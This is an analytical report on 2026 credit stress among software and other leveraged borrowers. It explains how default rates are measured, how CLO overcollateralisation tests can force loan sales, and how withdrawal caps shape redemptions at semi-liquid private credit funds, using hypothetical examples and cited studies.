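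The clearest weakness is among small companies in general. The investment bank Houlihan Lokey found that 18% of borrowers with EBITDA of $10 million to $20 million had lost more than a quarter of their EBITDA since taking out their loans, compared with 8% of somewhat larger companies (Noto, 2026, *Private Credit Defaults Signal Growing Borrower Stress*). In *Private Credit Quality Continues to Weaken* (2026), Morningstar DBRS reported 3.3 downgrades for every upgrade in the year to early February and blamed squeezed margins and rising debt. Both sets of figures cover all industries.

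Higher interest rates directly increase these companies' interest payments because their loans have floating rates. An increase of one percentage point in the benchmark would reduce a typical private credit borrower's interest cover from 2.2 to about 2.0, which is uncomfortable but manageable. But Halden already had no cash to spare, so the same increase would leave it $6 million short each year.

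A company in that position may ask to pay its interest in kind (PIK). The weakest tenth of borrowers rated by Morningstar DBRS relied heavily on outside support, including PIK, according to Alternative Credit Investor's *Defaults rise as credit quality weakens in Q1 2026* (2026). Houlihan Lokey treats loans amended to add PIK as a sign of hidden strain. A PIK option in the original contract is a less clear sign, because the borrower may be using the cash to grow.

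Lenders' own records show more trouble in software than the default rate does. Nearly 10% of the investments held by the largest BDCs were tied to borrowers with a distressed position, according to a September 2026 item in PitchBook's *Distressed & Defaults*. Software loans and second-lien loans, which borrowers repay only after first-lien loans, accounted for 89% of the increase in distressed debt over the year. In August, *Private credit defaults hit 5-year highs even as fundraising surges* (Randall, 2026) reported that defaults at Ares, Blackstone, Blue Owl and Golub were at their worst since 2021.

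Valuations are an imprecise measure because lenders disagree about them. PIMCO's *Software Stuck in a Trough* compared loans held by more than two BDCs and found that the average gap between the highest and lowest valuations reached a new high at the end of 2025. One fund's valuation may therefore be a poor guide to what a loan is worth.

### Why default rates run from 0.55% to 9.2%

Rating agencies define default differently and count different companies. Fitch alone publishes several default rates. *US Corporate Default Landscape Reshaped by Surprise Bankruptcy and Private Debt* (Fitch Ratings, 2025) gives its rate for leveraged loans. Fitch's highest rate for private credit covers 302 mostly mid-sized companies, 28 of which defaulted in 2025, according to *US private credit defaults hit record 9.2%* (The Star, 2026).

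| Loans | Period | Default rate | What counts as a default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leveraged loans, PitchBook | October 2026 | 0.55% | Payment defaults |
| Private credit, Houlihan Lokey in Noto | Third quarter of 2026 | 1.5% by amount, 3.7% by number | Payment defaults and covenant breaches |
| Private credit, Morningstar DBRS in Alternative Credit Investor | Year to early 2026 | 4% | Borrowers that the agency moved to a default rating |
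| Leveraged loans, Fitch Ratings | Year to September 2025 | 5.0% | Distressed exchanges as well as bankruptcies and missed payments |
| Private credit, Fitch in Yang Chen | Year to August 2026 | 6.3% | Also deferred interest, new PIK terms and maturity extensions caused by distress |
| Private credit, 302 companies, Fitch in The Star | 2025 | 9.2% | Includes bankruptcies and distressed exchanges |

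Suppose Halden's lenders let it pay interest in kind in 2026 and extend its loan in 2027. Halden has never missed a payment, so it doesn't appear in the first row of the table. Fitch's broader private credit measure could count it twice, once for each change. Between a missed payment and changes like these is a distressed exchange, in which lenders accept new debt or shares worth less than they were promised because they expect to get even less otherwise.

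Small companies also default more often, so default rates are higher when measured by number of borrowers than by dollars. Houlihan Lokey's figures for the same loans differ by more than two percentage points for this reason.

How default is defined can even reverse the trend. Crowdfund Insider's *Distressed Credit Market Continues to Reflect Pressures from Leveraged Loans, High-Yield Bonds* (2026) puts the default rate on leveraged loans at 1.29% in January 2026. The payment default rate had fallen to 0.55% by October. Fitch Ratings' *U.S. Private Credit Defaults Ease to 5.2% in October 2025* gives a private credit default rate of 5.2% for that month, and Fitch's rate rose to 6.3% in August 2026. The two measures cover different loans, but they fit a market in which struggling companies renegotiate before they miss a payment. Maturity extensions made up 45% of Fitch's August defaults, and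 deferred interest and payment-in-kind interest made up 47% over the year.

Some of these defaults will cost lenders nothing. Houlihan Lokey's default rate by amount rose from 0.8% to 1.5% in the third quarter, and covenant breaches accounted for about 98% of the increase. Chris Cessna, a managing director at the bank, told Noto that such a breach is an early warning and often ends in a waiver or an amendment. Mergers & Acquisitions' *How to Measure Trouble in 'Performing' Private Debt* (2026) suggests that how often lenders have to rewrite their loans may be a more useful measure than defaults.

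Software's default rate of 0.6% was the lowest of any sector in Fitch's sample, while healthcare, industrial and manufacturing companies each had a rate of 9.9%. Fitch counts new PIK terms and distressed extensions as defaults, so lenders' leniency can't easily explain software's low rate. But that rate represents no more than two defaults. Fitch tracks about 1,300 companies, and at most a third of them sell software, since it was the third-largest sector at the start of the year.

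The software default rate was 7.5% in January 2025, according to Funds Society, so software defaults were much more common before the AI sell-off than during it. High interest rates explain those earlier defaults better than AI does, because AI agents were not yet taking much work from business software.

### AI, interest rates or the purchase price?

We can't tell what caused a fall in a company's value from the fall alone. In the earlier formula for Halden, the multiple depended on the return buyers want minus the growth they expect. If buyers raise their required return from 10% to 12% because interest rates are higher, the multiple falls from 15 to 10.7. It falls by the same amount if they instead cut their growth forecast from 5% to 3% because of AI. In either case, a lender willing to lend 40% of the company's value would lend $429 million instead of $600 million, even if EBITDA stayed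 at $100 million.

Interest rates affect every heavily indebted borrower, while AI affects some much more than others, so comparing companies helps separate the two effects. The falls in loan prices in early 2026 were concentrated in software and followed AI releases, so fear of AI was probably the main cause. However, Li and colleagues found that the companies most vulnerable to AI also had the weakest finances. Debt may therefore explain some of the extra fall in their loan prices. The October declines extended to other industries, which makes interest rates a more likely cause.

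Three troubled borrowers show different mixes of these causes. Medallia's lenders are now taking it over from Thoma Bravo, which bought it for 32 times its recent annual earnings of about $200 million. At 14 times earnings, the price of the hypothetical Marlow, Medallia would have been worth $2.8 billion, which is what it owed, so the sponsor's stake would have been almost worthless even without any AI discount. Benchmark rates were also nearly 4 percentage points higher at the end of 2025 than in 2021, adding roughly $110 million to an annual interest bill of about $300 million. AI may have slowed Medallia's growth or put off buyers, but the purchase price and interest rates can explain most of the damage.

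Quest Software sells tools for managing databases and corporate networks. The private equity firm Clearlake agreed to buy it in late 2021, when benchmark rates were close to zero, and Quest restructured its debt in mid-2025. The restructuring happened before Claude Cowork existed, so AI was probably not the main reason for it. According to Li Jia, by October 2026 Quest was again one of the three largest contributors to distressed loans, along with the software companies CDK Global and Qlik. Fear of AI may have made this second round of trouble worse.

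Sophos, which had to extend its loans after private lenders turned it down, is a milder case. Vukelj calls the extension an amendment and doesn't call it a default. AI could increase demand for Sophos's cybersecurity products as easily as replace them, so any harm to the company may have come mainly from lenders' reluctance to take on more software loans.

Distressed-debt investors also blame several causes. Tony Yoseloff of Davidson Kempner attributed private credit's problems to software, interest rates and excessive valuations, JRJ reported. Apollo's *The Distress in Software Is About To Get Worse* blamed AI and persistently high rates. The causes reinforce each other, because a company that paid a high price with borrowed money is less able to absorb lost customers or higher interest costs.

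### Less money for software

Lenders have cut back on lending to software companies before suffering large losses. Software companies received 22% of the money in new private credit loans to sponsor-owned companies in 2025 but only 15% in 2026 up to early October, according to Vukelj. That share had reached 27% in 2020 and 2022. Software's share of the number of loans fell less, from 16% to 12%, so the average software loan has also become smaller relative to other loans.

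Some of this may reflect fewer software buyouts, but lenders' reluctance is clearly part of it, because bankers had to approach dozens of lenders to finance companies that once had plenty of offers. New software loans were also dormant in the leveraged loan market in March because managers didn't want to add to their holdings, according to CreditSights' *Software New Issue BSL Covenant Terms*. Until recently, software loans had looser terms than loans in other industries.

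Lenders still lend to companies they like. The merger of Highspot and Seismic, which make software for sales teams, attracted more than $600 million in lending at 4.75 percentage points over the benchmark rate. The loan had covenants based on recurring revenue, a feature of easier credit conditions. Lenders were also considering an $800 million loan for the purchase of Actimize, whose financial compliance software they thought AI would struggle to replace.

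Lenders had become cautious about only some borrowers. In October, investors in new leveraged buyout loans were accepting less compensation for the borrowers' debt levels than at any time since 2007, according to PitchBook. Private credit fundraising in the second quarter was on pace for a record year. The shortage of credit mainly threatens software companies that need to refinance, whereas a general shortage would have raised defaults across the economy.

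### What defaults can't show until the loans fall due

Missed interest payments are a good test of whether a company can survive this year, but not of whether it can repay its loan. Only about a tenth of BDCs' software lending was due before 2028, so most borrowers haven't yet had to find a new lender.

Suppose there are 100 companies like Halden. Four have loans due in 2026, six in 2027 and 30 in 2028. If half of those companies can't refinance each year, two will default in 2026, three in 2027 and 15 in 2028. Defaults would rise fivefold between 2027 and 2028 even if neither AI nor interest rates changed. Early refinancing would make the jump smaller, and a recovery in software valuations could prevent it.

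The record so far counts against the fastest kind of obsolescence. PitchBook's *Software at a Crossroads* (March 2026) set out three possibilities for software companies: slower growth, falling revenue and rapid displacement by AI. It described the last as the most damaging but less likely. If AI had rapidly displaced many of these companies during 2026, more of them should already have run short of cash to pay interest. The low default rate is much weaker evidence against a slow decline, because many customers haven't yet had a chance to leave. A customer that signed a three-year contract in December 2025 won't have to decide whether to renew until late 2028, when many of the loans will also be due.

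## How would losses spread through leveraged loans and CLOs?

A borrower's downgrade can hurt other companies even if the borrower never misses a payment. Collateralised loan obligations (CLOs) own about two thirds of US leveraged loans, and their contracts penalise them for holding too many loans with low credit ratings. If rating agencies downgraded many software companies at about the same time, CLO managers might sell other companies' loans to stay within the rules.

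### How a CLO pays its investors

Ashby is a hypothetical CLO that owns $500 million of loans to 250 companies. It raised the money by issuing $325 million of senior notes, $125 million of junior notes and $50 million of equity. *Fire-sale risk in the leveraged loan market* (Elkamhi and Nozawa, 2022) uses the same proportions in an example. Senior notes often have the highest rating, AAA, when the CLO issues them.

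Ashby pays out the interest it receives in a fixed order. The manager takes a first fee, then the senior noteholders get their interest, then the junior noteholders. The manager then takes a second fee, and the equity investors get whatever is left. Losses fall in the reverse order, so the equity investors lose money first.

Ashby must also pass an overcollateralisation test, which compares its loans with the notes they support:

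ratio = counted value of loans ÷ notes outstanding

Ashby has $500 million of loans and $450 million of notes, so its ratio is 111.1%. Its contract sets a minimum, or trigger, of 105%. A separate test counts only the senior notes, and Ashby's ratio on that test is 154%.

A CLO counts most loans at face value, whatever their market price, and defaulted loans at roughly what they would fetch. Loans rated CCC or lower, which are close to default, count at face value only up to a limit, typically 7.5% of the portfolio. The CLO has to count any excess at market price, starting with the lowest-priced of these loans.

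Suppose downgrades raise Ashby's CCC loans to 14% of its portfolio. The excess over the limit is 6.5% of the portfolio, or $32.5 million. If those loans trade at 60 cents on the dollar, the downgrades alone reduce the counted value by $13 million. The table also includes separate defaults, with the defaulted loans valued at 40 cents on the dollar.

| $ million | At the start | Defaults of 4% | Defaults of 8% |
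|---|---|---|---|
| Face value of loans | 500 | 500 | 500 |
| Deduction for excess CCC loans | 0 | 13 | 13 |
| Deduction for defaulted loans | 0 | 12 | 24 |
| Counted value | 500 | 475 | 463 |
| Ratio to $450 million of notes | 111.1% | 105.6% | 102.9% |
| Result at a 105% trigger | Pass | Pass | Fail |

When Ashby fails the test, it has to stop paying its junior noteholders and equity investors and use that money to repay senior notes or, in the CLO's early years, to buy more loans. Repaying $9 million of notes would bring the ratio back to 105%. If those investors normally received $3 million a quarter, they would receive nothing for nine months. Ashby would not have to sell anything, and its senior noteholders would be safer because they would get some of their money back early.

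### Why a downgrade can lead to a sale

CLO managers try to avoid failing because they lose their second fee and may find it harder to raise money again. Elkamhi and Nozawa found that managers whose CLOs had low ratios were less likely to launch another.

Selling the wrong loan would make Ashby's ratio worse. If it sells a B-rated loan for 80 cents, it loses 20 cents of counted value on each dollar, because it had been counting the loan at face value. Elkamhi and Nozawa show that selling such a loan and repaying notes with the cash raises the ratio R only if the price P, in cents, is high enough:

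P > 100 ÷ R

At a ratio of 102.9%, Ashby would need a price above 97 cents. It can sell its excess CCC loans without this penalty because it already counts them at market price, but selling all $32.5 million of them at 60 cents would raise the ratio only from 102.9% to 103.0%.

*The externalities of fire sales* (Kundu, 2023) describes a more effective method, which is to sell the better CCC loans and keep the worst. Suppose Ashby's other CCC loans trade at 92 cents. If it sells $32.5 million of them, its CCC loans fall back to 7.5% of the portfolio, and the 60-cent loans count at face value again. Its ratio rises to 105.2% and it passes the test, but the CCC loans it still holds are the ones most likely to default.

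Kundu calls this contractual arbitrage. *Covenant-Driven Fire Sales*, a later version of the paper, gives a more extreme example, in which a CLO's ratio rises from 94% to 99.6% when its manager sells CCC loans worth 95 cents on the dollar and keeps others worth 20. Other rules in real contracts would reduce the gain, since a loan priced at 20 cents might count as defaulted. But managers often have the opportunity to make such trades. Between 2013 and 2015, the average CCC loan traded at 85 cents, while the cheapest one in each CLO averaged 58.

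Downgrades of software companies could therefore lead Ashby to sell a struggling dental-chair maker's loan, because that loan still fetches a decent price.

### How the 2014 oil slump reached other companies

The LSTA, the loan market's US trade body, disagrees that CLOs are forced sellers. Its *Systemic Risk (or Not!) in Loans and CLOs* argues that CLOs issue long-term notes and face no pressure from changes in market prices. Noteholders indeed cannot demand early repayment, but the claim about market prices overlooks the treatment of excess CCC loans. *Financial Covenants and Fire Sales in Closed-End Funds*, another paper by Kundu, found that loans held by CLOs near their limits returned significantly less than those held by other CLOs.

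Kundu used the fall in oil prices that began in June 2014 to test whether such pressure spreads between industries. Suppose two similar companies have nothing to do with oil, but one borrowed from CLOs that held many oil loans and the other from CLOs that held few. If CLO rules don't matter, cheaper oil should not make the first company's loans fall further than the second's.

Kundu measured each company's indirect exposure as the share of oil and gas loans in the CLOs that held its debt, giving more weight to the CLOs that held more of it. The study then compared prices before and after the plunge, using CLO records from 2013 to 2015. In simplified form, the model is:

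loan price = company effect + month effect + β × (oil share of its CLOs × after June 2014)

The company effect removes lasting differences between companies, and the month effect removes anything that moved all loan prices together. The coefficient β measures how much further a company's loan prices fell for each extra percentage point of oil exposure in its lenders' portfolios.

The CLOs came under pressure because each extra percentage point of oil loans in a CLO's portfolio reduced its room above its strictest trigger by 0.2% to 0.5%, and the typical CLO had less than 4% to spare. They sold more of their non-oil loans, and each percentage point of a non-oil borrower's indirect exposure to oil through the CLOs lowered the price of its loans by 0.6 to 1.8 cents on the dollar. A borrower at the 75th percentile of exposure had about 3 points more than one at the 25th, so even the lowest estimate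 implies an extra fall of about 1.8 cents.

These companies then paid more to borrow. For each point of exposure, the interest rate on a refinanced loan rose by about 0.2 percentage points and the loan fell due four to five months sooner. Companies drew more on their bank credit lines, invested less and hired more slowly. Loan prices fell until about 18 months after the oil plunge began, then slowly recovered.

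The effects were more than five times as large for distressed companies as for the rest. Kundu counts a company as distressed if it defaulted on a loan during the period. So the oil slump mostly hurt companies that were already weak. They probably had not simply become riskier for some other reason, because interest rates on the loans that banks usually keep did not clearly rise with exposure. But the findings on investment and hiring cover only about 300 listed companies, and many CLO borrowers are private.

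US CLOs now have about 12% of their loans in software, while the average CLO in Kundu's data had 2% in oil and gas. Kundu's results come from comparing CLOs that held a lot of oil and gas loans with CLOs that held few, so it would be a mistake to multiply them by six to estimate the effect of a software shock. In 2014, the CLOs with few oil and gas loans could buy what the others sold. Almost every CLO owns software loans, so few might have room to buy after a software shock.

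### Why it matters that CLOs own the same loans

Elkamhi and Nozawa studied what happens when many CLOs have little room above their triggers at the same time. They followed loans that rating agencies downgraded from B or higher to CCC or lower between 2007 and 2020. On average, a CLO had a 13.3% chance of selling such a loan in the three months starting with the downgrade. The chance was 3.5 percentage points higher for the third of CLOs with the least room than for the third with the most.

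Among 838 downgraded loans, those that many constrained CLOs owned had lost 8.5% by the week of the downgrade, after adjusting for movements in the wider market, while the others had lost 5.1%. The gap of 3.4 percentage points had disappeared 20 weeks later. It should have lasted if constrained managers had simply chosen worse loans, so forced selling seems to explain about 40% of the fall in the first group's prices.

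CLOs own similar loans because they have to diversify. The number of CLOs grew much faster than the number of companies whose loans they could buy, so each new CLO spread its money across largely the same borrowers. In 2020 the ten largest borrowers each owed money to an average of 569 of the 700 CLOs for which Elkamhi and Nozawa had test results. Creditflux's *Global credit funds & CLO's* calculated that the portfolios of two US managers overlapped by 35.3% on average in February 2020.

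Elkamhi and Nozawa then estimated what would have happened if the ten largest borrowers had defaulted in December 2019 and lenders had recovered half their money. They found that 44% of CLOs would have failed their junior tests, about as many as after the 2008 financial crisis. The ten borrowers made up 7.9% of the average CLO's loans, so a 50% loss on those loans would cost it about 4% of its portfolio. The average CLO's ratio was only about 4 percentage points above its junior trigger, so a loss of that size could make many CLOs fail.

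About two thirds of the software loans in CLOs would have to default, with the same recovery rate, to do the same damage through defaults alone. That would be extreme for an industry that includes cybersecurity companies and hospital record systems. But downgrades could cause CLOs to fail their tests well before defaults reached that level.

No individual CLO manager has much reason to prevent this. *Financial Market Structure and the Supply of Safe Assets* (Xu, 2022) presents a theoretical model in which CLOs can issue more senior notes because they expect to be able to trade loans with other lenders. In a downturn, that trading pushes loan prices down, but each manager ignores the effect of its own sales, so too many CLOs are created.

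### Funds that investors can leave every day

Loan mutual funds and exchange-traded funds (ETFs) own roughly $170 billion of US leveraged loans. Unlike CLOs, they let investors leave on any business day. A US mutual fund has to pay departing investors within seven days, but a loan sale often takes longer to settle. Funds cover the gap with cash, bonds they can sell quickly and credit lines from banks.

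The delay can give investors a reason to leave early. Suppose a fund values its loans at 95 cents but can sell quickly only at 90. If a tenth of its investors leave, they are paid at the 95-cent value, and the investors who stay lose 0.6% covering the difference. If 30% leave, the rest lose 2.4%. ETF investors usually sell their shares to someone else on an exchange, so a rush to leave may appear first as a lower share price. But when large dealers return shares to the ETF for cash, the ETF has to sell loans too.

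CLOs can help by buying what these funds sell. If Ashby pays 95 cents for a loan that it can count at 100, its test ratio rises, so a moderate fall in prices gives it a reason to buy. Emin, James and colleagues (2021) found that CLOs did this when loan funds had large outflows, but bought only loans they could count at face value. Other loans were at risk of fire sales. A CLO would have little reason to buy a CCC-rated loan to a software company that AI might replace, so the funds that owned it would have to find another buyer.

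Falling prices are less certain to start a large wave of withdrawals. Elkamhi and Nozawa estimated that a 1% lower return on the loan market reduced the following quarter's flows into loan mutual funds by 0.34% of assets, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out no effect. Investors responded more clearly to their own fund's returns, so a fund with many software loans could lose investors even if the wider market held up.

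### March 2020

The pandemic tested CLOs and loan funds at once. The average price of a US leveraged loan fell from about 97 cents on the dollar in January 2020 to about 76 cents on 23 March. Rating agencies then downgraded many borrowers. In Elkamhi and Nozawa's data, the average share of CLO loans rated CCC or lower rose from 9.9% in 2019 to 14.6% in 2020. These figures are high because Elkamhi and Nozawa used the lower rating when agencies disagreed. The average room above the junior trigger shrank from 3.8 to 2.4 percentage points.

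In 2020, about 20% of CLOs failed their junior tests and some junior notes lost their ratings, but rating agencies did not downgrade any senior notes. No CLO notes originally rated AAA defaulted in the 2008 crisis.

Ashby's structure explains the senior notes' record. Its portfolio would have to lose 35% of its value before the senior noteholders lost anything. If 12% of its loans were to software companies and all of those loans became worthless, the losses would wipe out the equity and a small part of the junior notes. AI would have to ruin many borrowers outside software to threaten the remaining notes. Banks and insurers are therefore much safer holding senior CLO notes than junior ones.

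Forced sales also did less harm in 2020 than in the previous crisis. Over the 20 weeks ending with the downgrade, loans downgraded in 2020 lost an average of 4.4% more than market movements would explain, compared with 17.3% in 2008 and 2009 and 1.3% in the calm years between. Kundu repeated the oil study on the industries the pandemic hit hardest and found that trouble still spread to other borrowers. Each extra point of exposure to those industries lowered the price of an unrelated company's loan by 0.7 to 1.7 cents.

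2020 is a difficult test to interpret because the Federal Reserve intervened in credit markets. It did not buy leveraged loans, but it bought corporate bonds and ETFs that held them, which helped some companies borrow elsewhere and avoid default. It also lent against the senior notes of certain new CLOs. Elkamhi and Nozawa estimated that this support, together with the money available to other loan buyers, explained about a third of the improvement on 2008 and 2009. CLOs also had larger cushions against losses than before the financial crisis.

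A slump confined to software would give the Federal Reserve much less reason to intervene than it had in 2020, and would probably last longer. Average loan prices recovered to about 96 cents on the dollar by the end of 2020 because most borrowers' customers returned and rescue policies kept credit available. After an obsolescence shock, the price drop caused by forced selling might reverse within months, but the companies would still be worth less.

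### How CLOs and loan funds have fared in 2026

CLOs showed little sign of forced selling in the first nine months of 2026. The rating agency Egan-Jones reported that its measures of the CLOs it rates were steady through September (EconoTimes, *Egan-Jones Says Metrics in Rated CLOs Held Steady in September*, 2026). The median CLO had 6.1% of its assets rated CCC+ or lower, below the usual 7.5% limit. Egan-Jones is one of the smaller agencies, so the CLOs it rates may not represent the whole market.

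CLO managers became more cautious, and in March they were reluctant to add software loans. This could matter more than forced sales, because Kundu puts CLOs' share of new institutional leveraged loans at up to 75%. A software company whose loan is due in 2028 will find it hard to replace CLOs that don't want to lend to it again.

Loan funds had to recognise the fall in software loan prices immediately. But the leveraged loan index as a whole lost less than 2% in the early sell-off. By Elkamhi and Nozawa's estimate, a fall of that size would reduce the next quarter's flows by only about 0.6% of assets. If funds had urgently needed cash, they would probably have sold more loans outside software, and those prices would have fallen further.

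Market prices mostly don't affect CLO tests until a rating agency downgrades the borrower. Ashby would count a B-minus software loan at face value even if it traded at 70 cents on the dollar. This helps explain why CLOs looked healthy in September even though the amount of distressed leveraged loans was close to a record by early October.

CLOs are therefore more exposed to a burst of downgrades than to a fall in prices. More than half of the software loans due in 2028 are rated B-minus or lower, and B-minus is only one step above CCC+. S&P expected AI's effect on credit to be gradual, which would give managers time to sell some loans and collect repayments on others.

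A sudden reassessment would be harder to manage. Suppose agencies cut every software loan in Ashby's portfolio to CCC, on top of the 6.1% already rated CCC, and the excess traded at 60 cents. Ashby's ratio would fall to 106.4%, but it would still pass the test because it started with 6.1 percentage points of room. If a CLO started with 4.3 points, the average between 2007 and 2020, its ratio would fall to 104.6% and it would fail the test, even if no software company had missed a payment.

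## Can investors run on private credit funds that cap withdrawals?

Investors can run on a capped fund, but their money leaves slowly. A semi-liquid fund that buys back 5% of its shares every quarter shrinks by about 19% in a year, however many investors ask to leave. A failing bank can lose a larger share of its deposits in a day. But the cap doesn't remove investors' reasons to rush, and in early 2026 investors in one fund asked to withdraw about eight times what a 5% cap allows.

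Perpetual BDCs hold most of the money in semi-liquid private credit. If investors ask for more than a fund will pay, each gets the same fraction of their request and has to ask again next quarter for the rest. The manager can choose to pay more than 5%, or nothing.

### Requests and payments in 2026

Redemption requests had been rising for a year before they became a crisis for any fund. Wang found in *BDC Redemption Requests Exceed 10% in Q2* that requests at the median non-traded BDC rose from about 0.64% of shares in the first quarter of 2025 to 3.24% in the second quarter of 2026. Across all these funds, requests totaled 9.67% of NAV in the first quarter of 2026 and 11.12% in the second. Since the median was below the 5% cap, at least half of the funds could pay every request in full. Requests were heaviest at funds with more than $5 billion of net assets.

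At first some managers paid out more than they had to. Five BDCs bought back more than 5% in the last quarter of 2025, according to CAIA's *Carried Interest* (2026). Requests then grew too large for most managers to do this. Investors asked to withdraw over $20 billion from semi-liquid private credit funds in the first quarter of 2026, according to Financial Times figures cited by SRS Acquiom, a merger services firm.

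Blackstone's fund, BCRED, has $82.5 billion of assets, many of them bought with borrowed money. In the first quarter, investors asked to withdraw $3.8 billion, or 7.9% of the fund, according to Powell in *Semi-liquid private credit funds are facing their first real test*. Blackstone and its employees put in their own money so that the fund could pay out more than its usual limit. Powell adds that funds run by Apollo, Ares and BlackRock came under similar pressure.

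Withdrawal requests were much larger relative to fund size at two Blue Owl funds, the flagship Blue Owl Credit Income Corp. (OCIC) and the smaller, technology-focused Blue Owl Technology Income Corp. (OTIC). Some reports confuse the funds. The Culled Criterion's *Semi-Liquid Private Credit Hits the Redemption Wall*, an AI-assisted article, attributed first-quarter requests of about 22% to a third Blue Owl fund and about 40% to OCIC. The 22% was OCIC's, so the 40% was almost certainly OTIC's. The table combines these figures with later quarters' figures from KSL's *Private credit roundup*, a Reuters story.

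| Requests as a share of the fund | OCIC | OTIC |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 21.9% | About 40% |
| Second quarter | 18.8% | 38.1% |
| Most that repeat requests could explain | 17.8% | About 37% |
| Third quarter | 16.8% | 39.0% |
| Most that repeat requests could explain | 14.5% | 34.8% |

Blue Owl said most requests came from investors asking again for money they had not received, and the arithmetic supports this. If OCIC paid 5% in the first quarter and every unpaid investor asked again, the leftover requests would equal 17.8% of the remaining shares ((21.9 − 5) ÷ 0.95). The actual second-quarter figure was only one percentage point higher.

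The same arithmetic makes the decline in requests at OCIC less reassuring, because the total should have fallen faster as the fund worked through the queue. By this estimate, new requests at OCIC rose from about 1% of shares in the second quarter to 2.3% in the third, and those at OTIC rose from about 1% to about 4%. Adding up Blue Owl's quarterly requests of $5.4 billion, $4.7 billion and $4.2 billion would also be misleading, because they include much of the same money two or three times.

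With a 5% cap, an OCIC investor would have received about 30 cents for each dollar requested in the third quarter, and an OTIC investor about 13 cents.

Other large funds had a better third quarter. Withdrawal requests at Goldman Sachs' GS Credit fund fell from 3.2% of shares to 2%, and it attracted about $400 million of new money. Requests also fell at BlackRock's flagship fund, according to KSL's *BlackRock private credit fund redemption requests ease in third quarter*. But the Federal Reserve's second *Financial Stability Report* of the year, published in mid-November, found that BDCs were still limiting withdrawals and that more money was still leaving than arriving, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

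### When did more money start leaving than arriving?

This first happened in the first quarter of 2026, according to *Funding Risks*, a chapter of the Federal Reserve's May report. The Culled Criterion dates it to the second quarter, citing Knowledge at Wharton's *Why Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds Are in Fragile Territory* (2026).

The difference probably comes from reinvested dividends. The Federal Reserve compared the withdrawals that the 14 largest perpetual BDCs accepted with the new money they received, and found a small net outflow. *The Fragility of Semi-Liquid Private Credit Funds* (Fang, Goldstein and Zeng, 2026), the research behind the Wharton article, also counted dividends that investors took as new shares. On that measure, first-quarter inflows slightly exceeded the $8.4 billion that funds paid out for withdrawals. Reinvested dividends leave a fund with more cash to meet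 withdrawals, but they don't show that anyone new wants to invest. The two studies also covered different numbers of funds.

The gap was much wider in the second quarter. According to the Culled Criterion, funds paid withdrawing investors $7.1 billion, left another $10.7 billion of requests unpaid and issued $3.8 billion of new shares. Requests therefore totaled $17.8 billion, or 11% of the $161 billion of net assets that the Federal Reserve counted in perpetual BDCs. This matches Wang's figure, so the amounts are probably about right even though the article confuses fund names. Investors as a group received 40 cents for each dollar they requested, and the net outflow after new share sales was $3.3 billion, about 2% of net assets.

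### How a fund finds the cash

Fang and colleagues used regulatory filings to follow 59 semi-liquid BDCs from 2024 to 2026. Around 80% of these funds' loans have no credit rating, compared with less than 35% at loan mutual funds, and most of the loans belong to fewer than ten fund managers. A manager who needs to sell therefore has few potential buyers who already know the borrower.

The funds hold cash worth 5.6% of net assets on average, enough to cover withdrawals at the cap for about one quarter. They have little reason to hold more, because a BDC must keep at least 70% of its assets in qualifying investments and managers typically earn no fee on cash. After expenses, the loans earn 2.8% of net assets a quarter, but the funds must pay out at least 90% of this income to keep their tax treatment. Some of the income is also payment-in-kind interest, which the funds have not received in cash.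 Loans due within the next quarter are worth less than 0.5% of net assets.

New investors used to supply the rest, but they tend to disappear when old ones leave. The correlation between the funds' share sales and their buybacks was −0.44. A fund that loses money must then sell loans, borrow or pay late. Powell gives the estimates from the June version of the paper for each percentage point of net assets that left a fund:

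- it sold unrated loans worth 0.87 points and more liquid loans worth 0.31 points
- its debt rose by 1.26 points.

At the end of the quarter, funds owed withdrawing investors about 69 cents for each dollar of withdrawals they had agreed to pay. Some funds gave these investors promissory notes that paid no interest. Correspondence from staff at the US securities regulator indicates that these funds may take up to 65 days to pay, while mutual funds have seven.

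The estimated loan sales and new debt total 2.4 points for each point withdrawn. That is far more than a fund needs to pay departing investors, so some of the cash must have gone elsewhere, perhaps into loans the fund had already promised. The debt estimate also looks unstable. The Culled Criterion puts it at 0.38, which is in the same direction but less than a third as large, apparently based on a later version of the paper that covers 52 funds and adds the second quarter of 2026.

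Calder, a hypothetical perpetual BDC, shows how borrowing builds up. It has $100 million in net assets, $80 million in debt and $5.5 million in cash. For a year, it pays out 5% a quarter to departing investors, receives no new money and borrows whatever its cash doesn't cover.

| $ million | Paid to leavers | Cash left | Debt | Net assets | Debt ÷ net assets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 5.5 | 80.0 | 100.0 | 0.80 |
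| First quarter | 5.0 | 0.5 | 80.0 | 95.0 | 0.84 |
| Second quarter | 4.8 | 0 | 84.3 | 90.3 | 0.93 |
| Third quarter | 4.5 | 0 | 88.8 | 85.7 | 1.04 |
| Fourth quarter | 4.3 | 0 | 93.1 | 81.5 | 1.14 |

Calder still owns the same $174.5 million of loans, and its debt is well below $2 for each dollar of equity, the legal limit for most BDCs. But fewer investors now bear the risk of those loans. A 10% fall in the loans' value would have cost investors 17% of their money at the start of the year and would cost the remaining investors 21% at the end.

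Selling loans instead would only partly avoid this. If Calder sold just enough to pay the departing investors, its debt would stay at $80 million while its net assets shrank, and the ratio would still rise to about 1. To hold the ratio at 0.8, Calder would have to sell $1.80 of loans for each dollar it paid out and use the other 80 cents to repay debt.

### How long could the funds keep paying?

The Federal Reserve was less concerned about withdrawals than Fang and colleagues. It found that the ten largest perpetual BDCs, which hold 80% of the sector's assets, had enough cash and available bank credit to cover net withdrawals at the 5% quarterly cap for at least nine months. Withdrawals over that period would total about 14% of net assets.

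Both findings can be right. The Federal Reserve examined whether the funds could pay withdrawals, counting bank credit as a source of cash, while Fang and colleagues examined how those payments would affect the remaining investors, for whom the same borrowing adds risk. Calder could pay withdrawals for a full year if its banks let it borrow $13 million more, but it would be a riskier fund by the end of the year.

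The estimate of three quarters is also pessimistic, because it assumes that the funds lose a net 5% every quarter. At the second quarter's rate of about 2%, the same cash and credit would last nearly two years. The estimate leaves out loan repayments and sales of leveraged loans, which would make the money last even longer.

Loan repayments could matter most. Critics of the paper object that it counts only repayments that are contractually due, but borrowers often repay early. If Calder's loans last four years on average, it collects about $11 million a quarter, more than twice what it owes the investors who are withdrawing. It could then pay them without borrowing, as long as it made fewer new loans.

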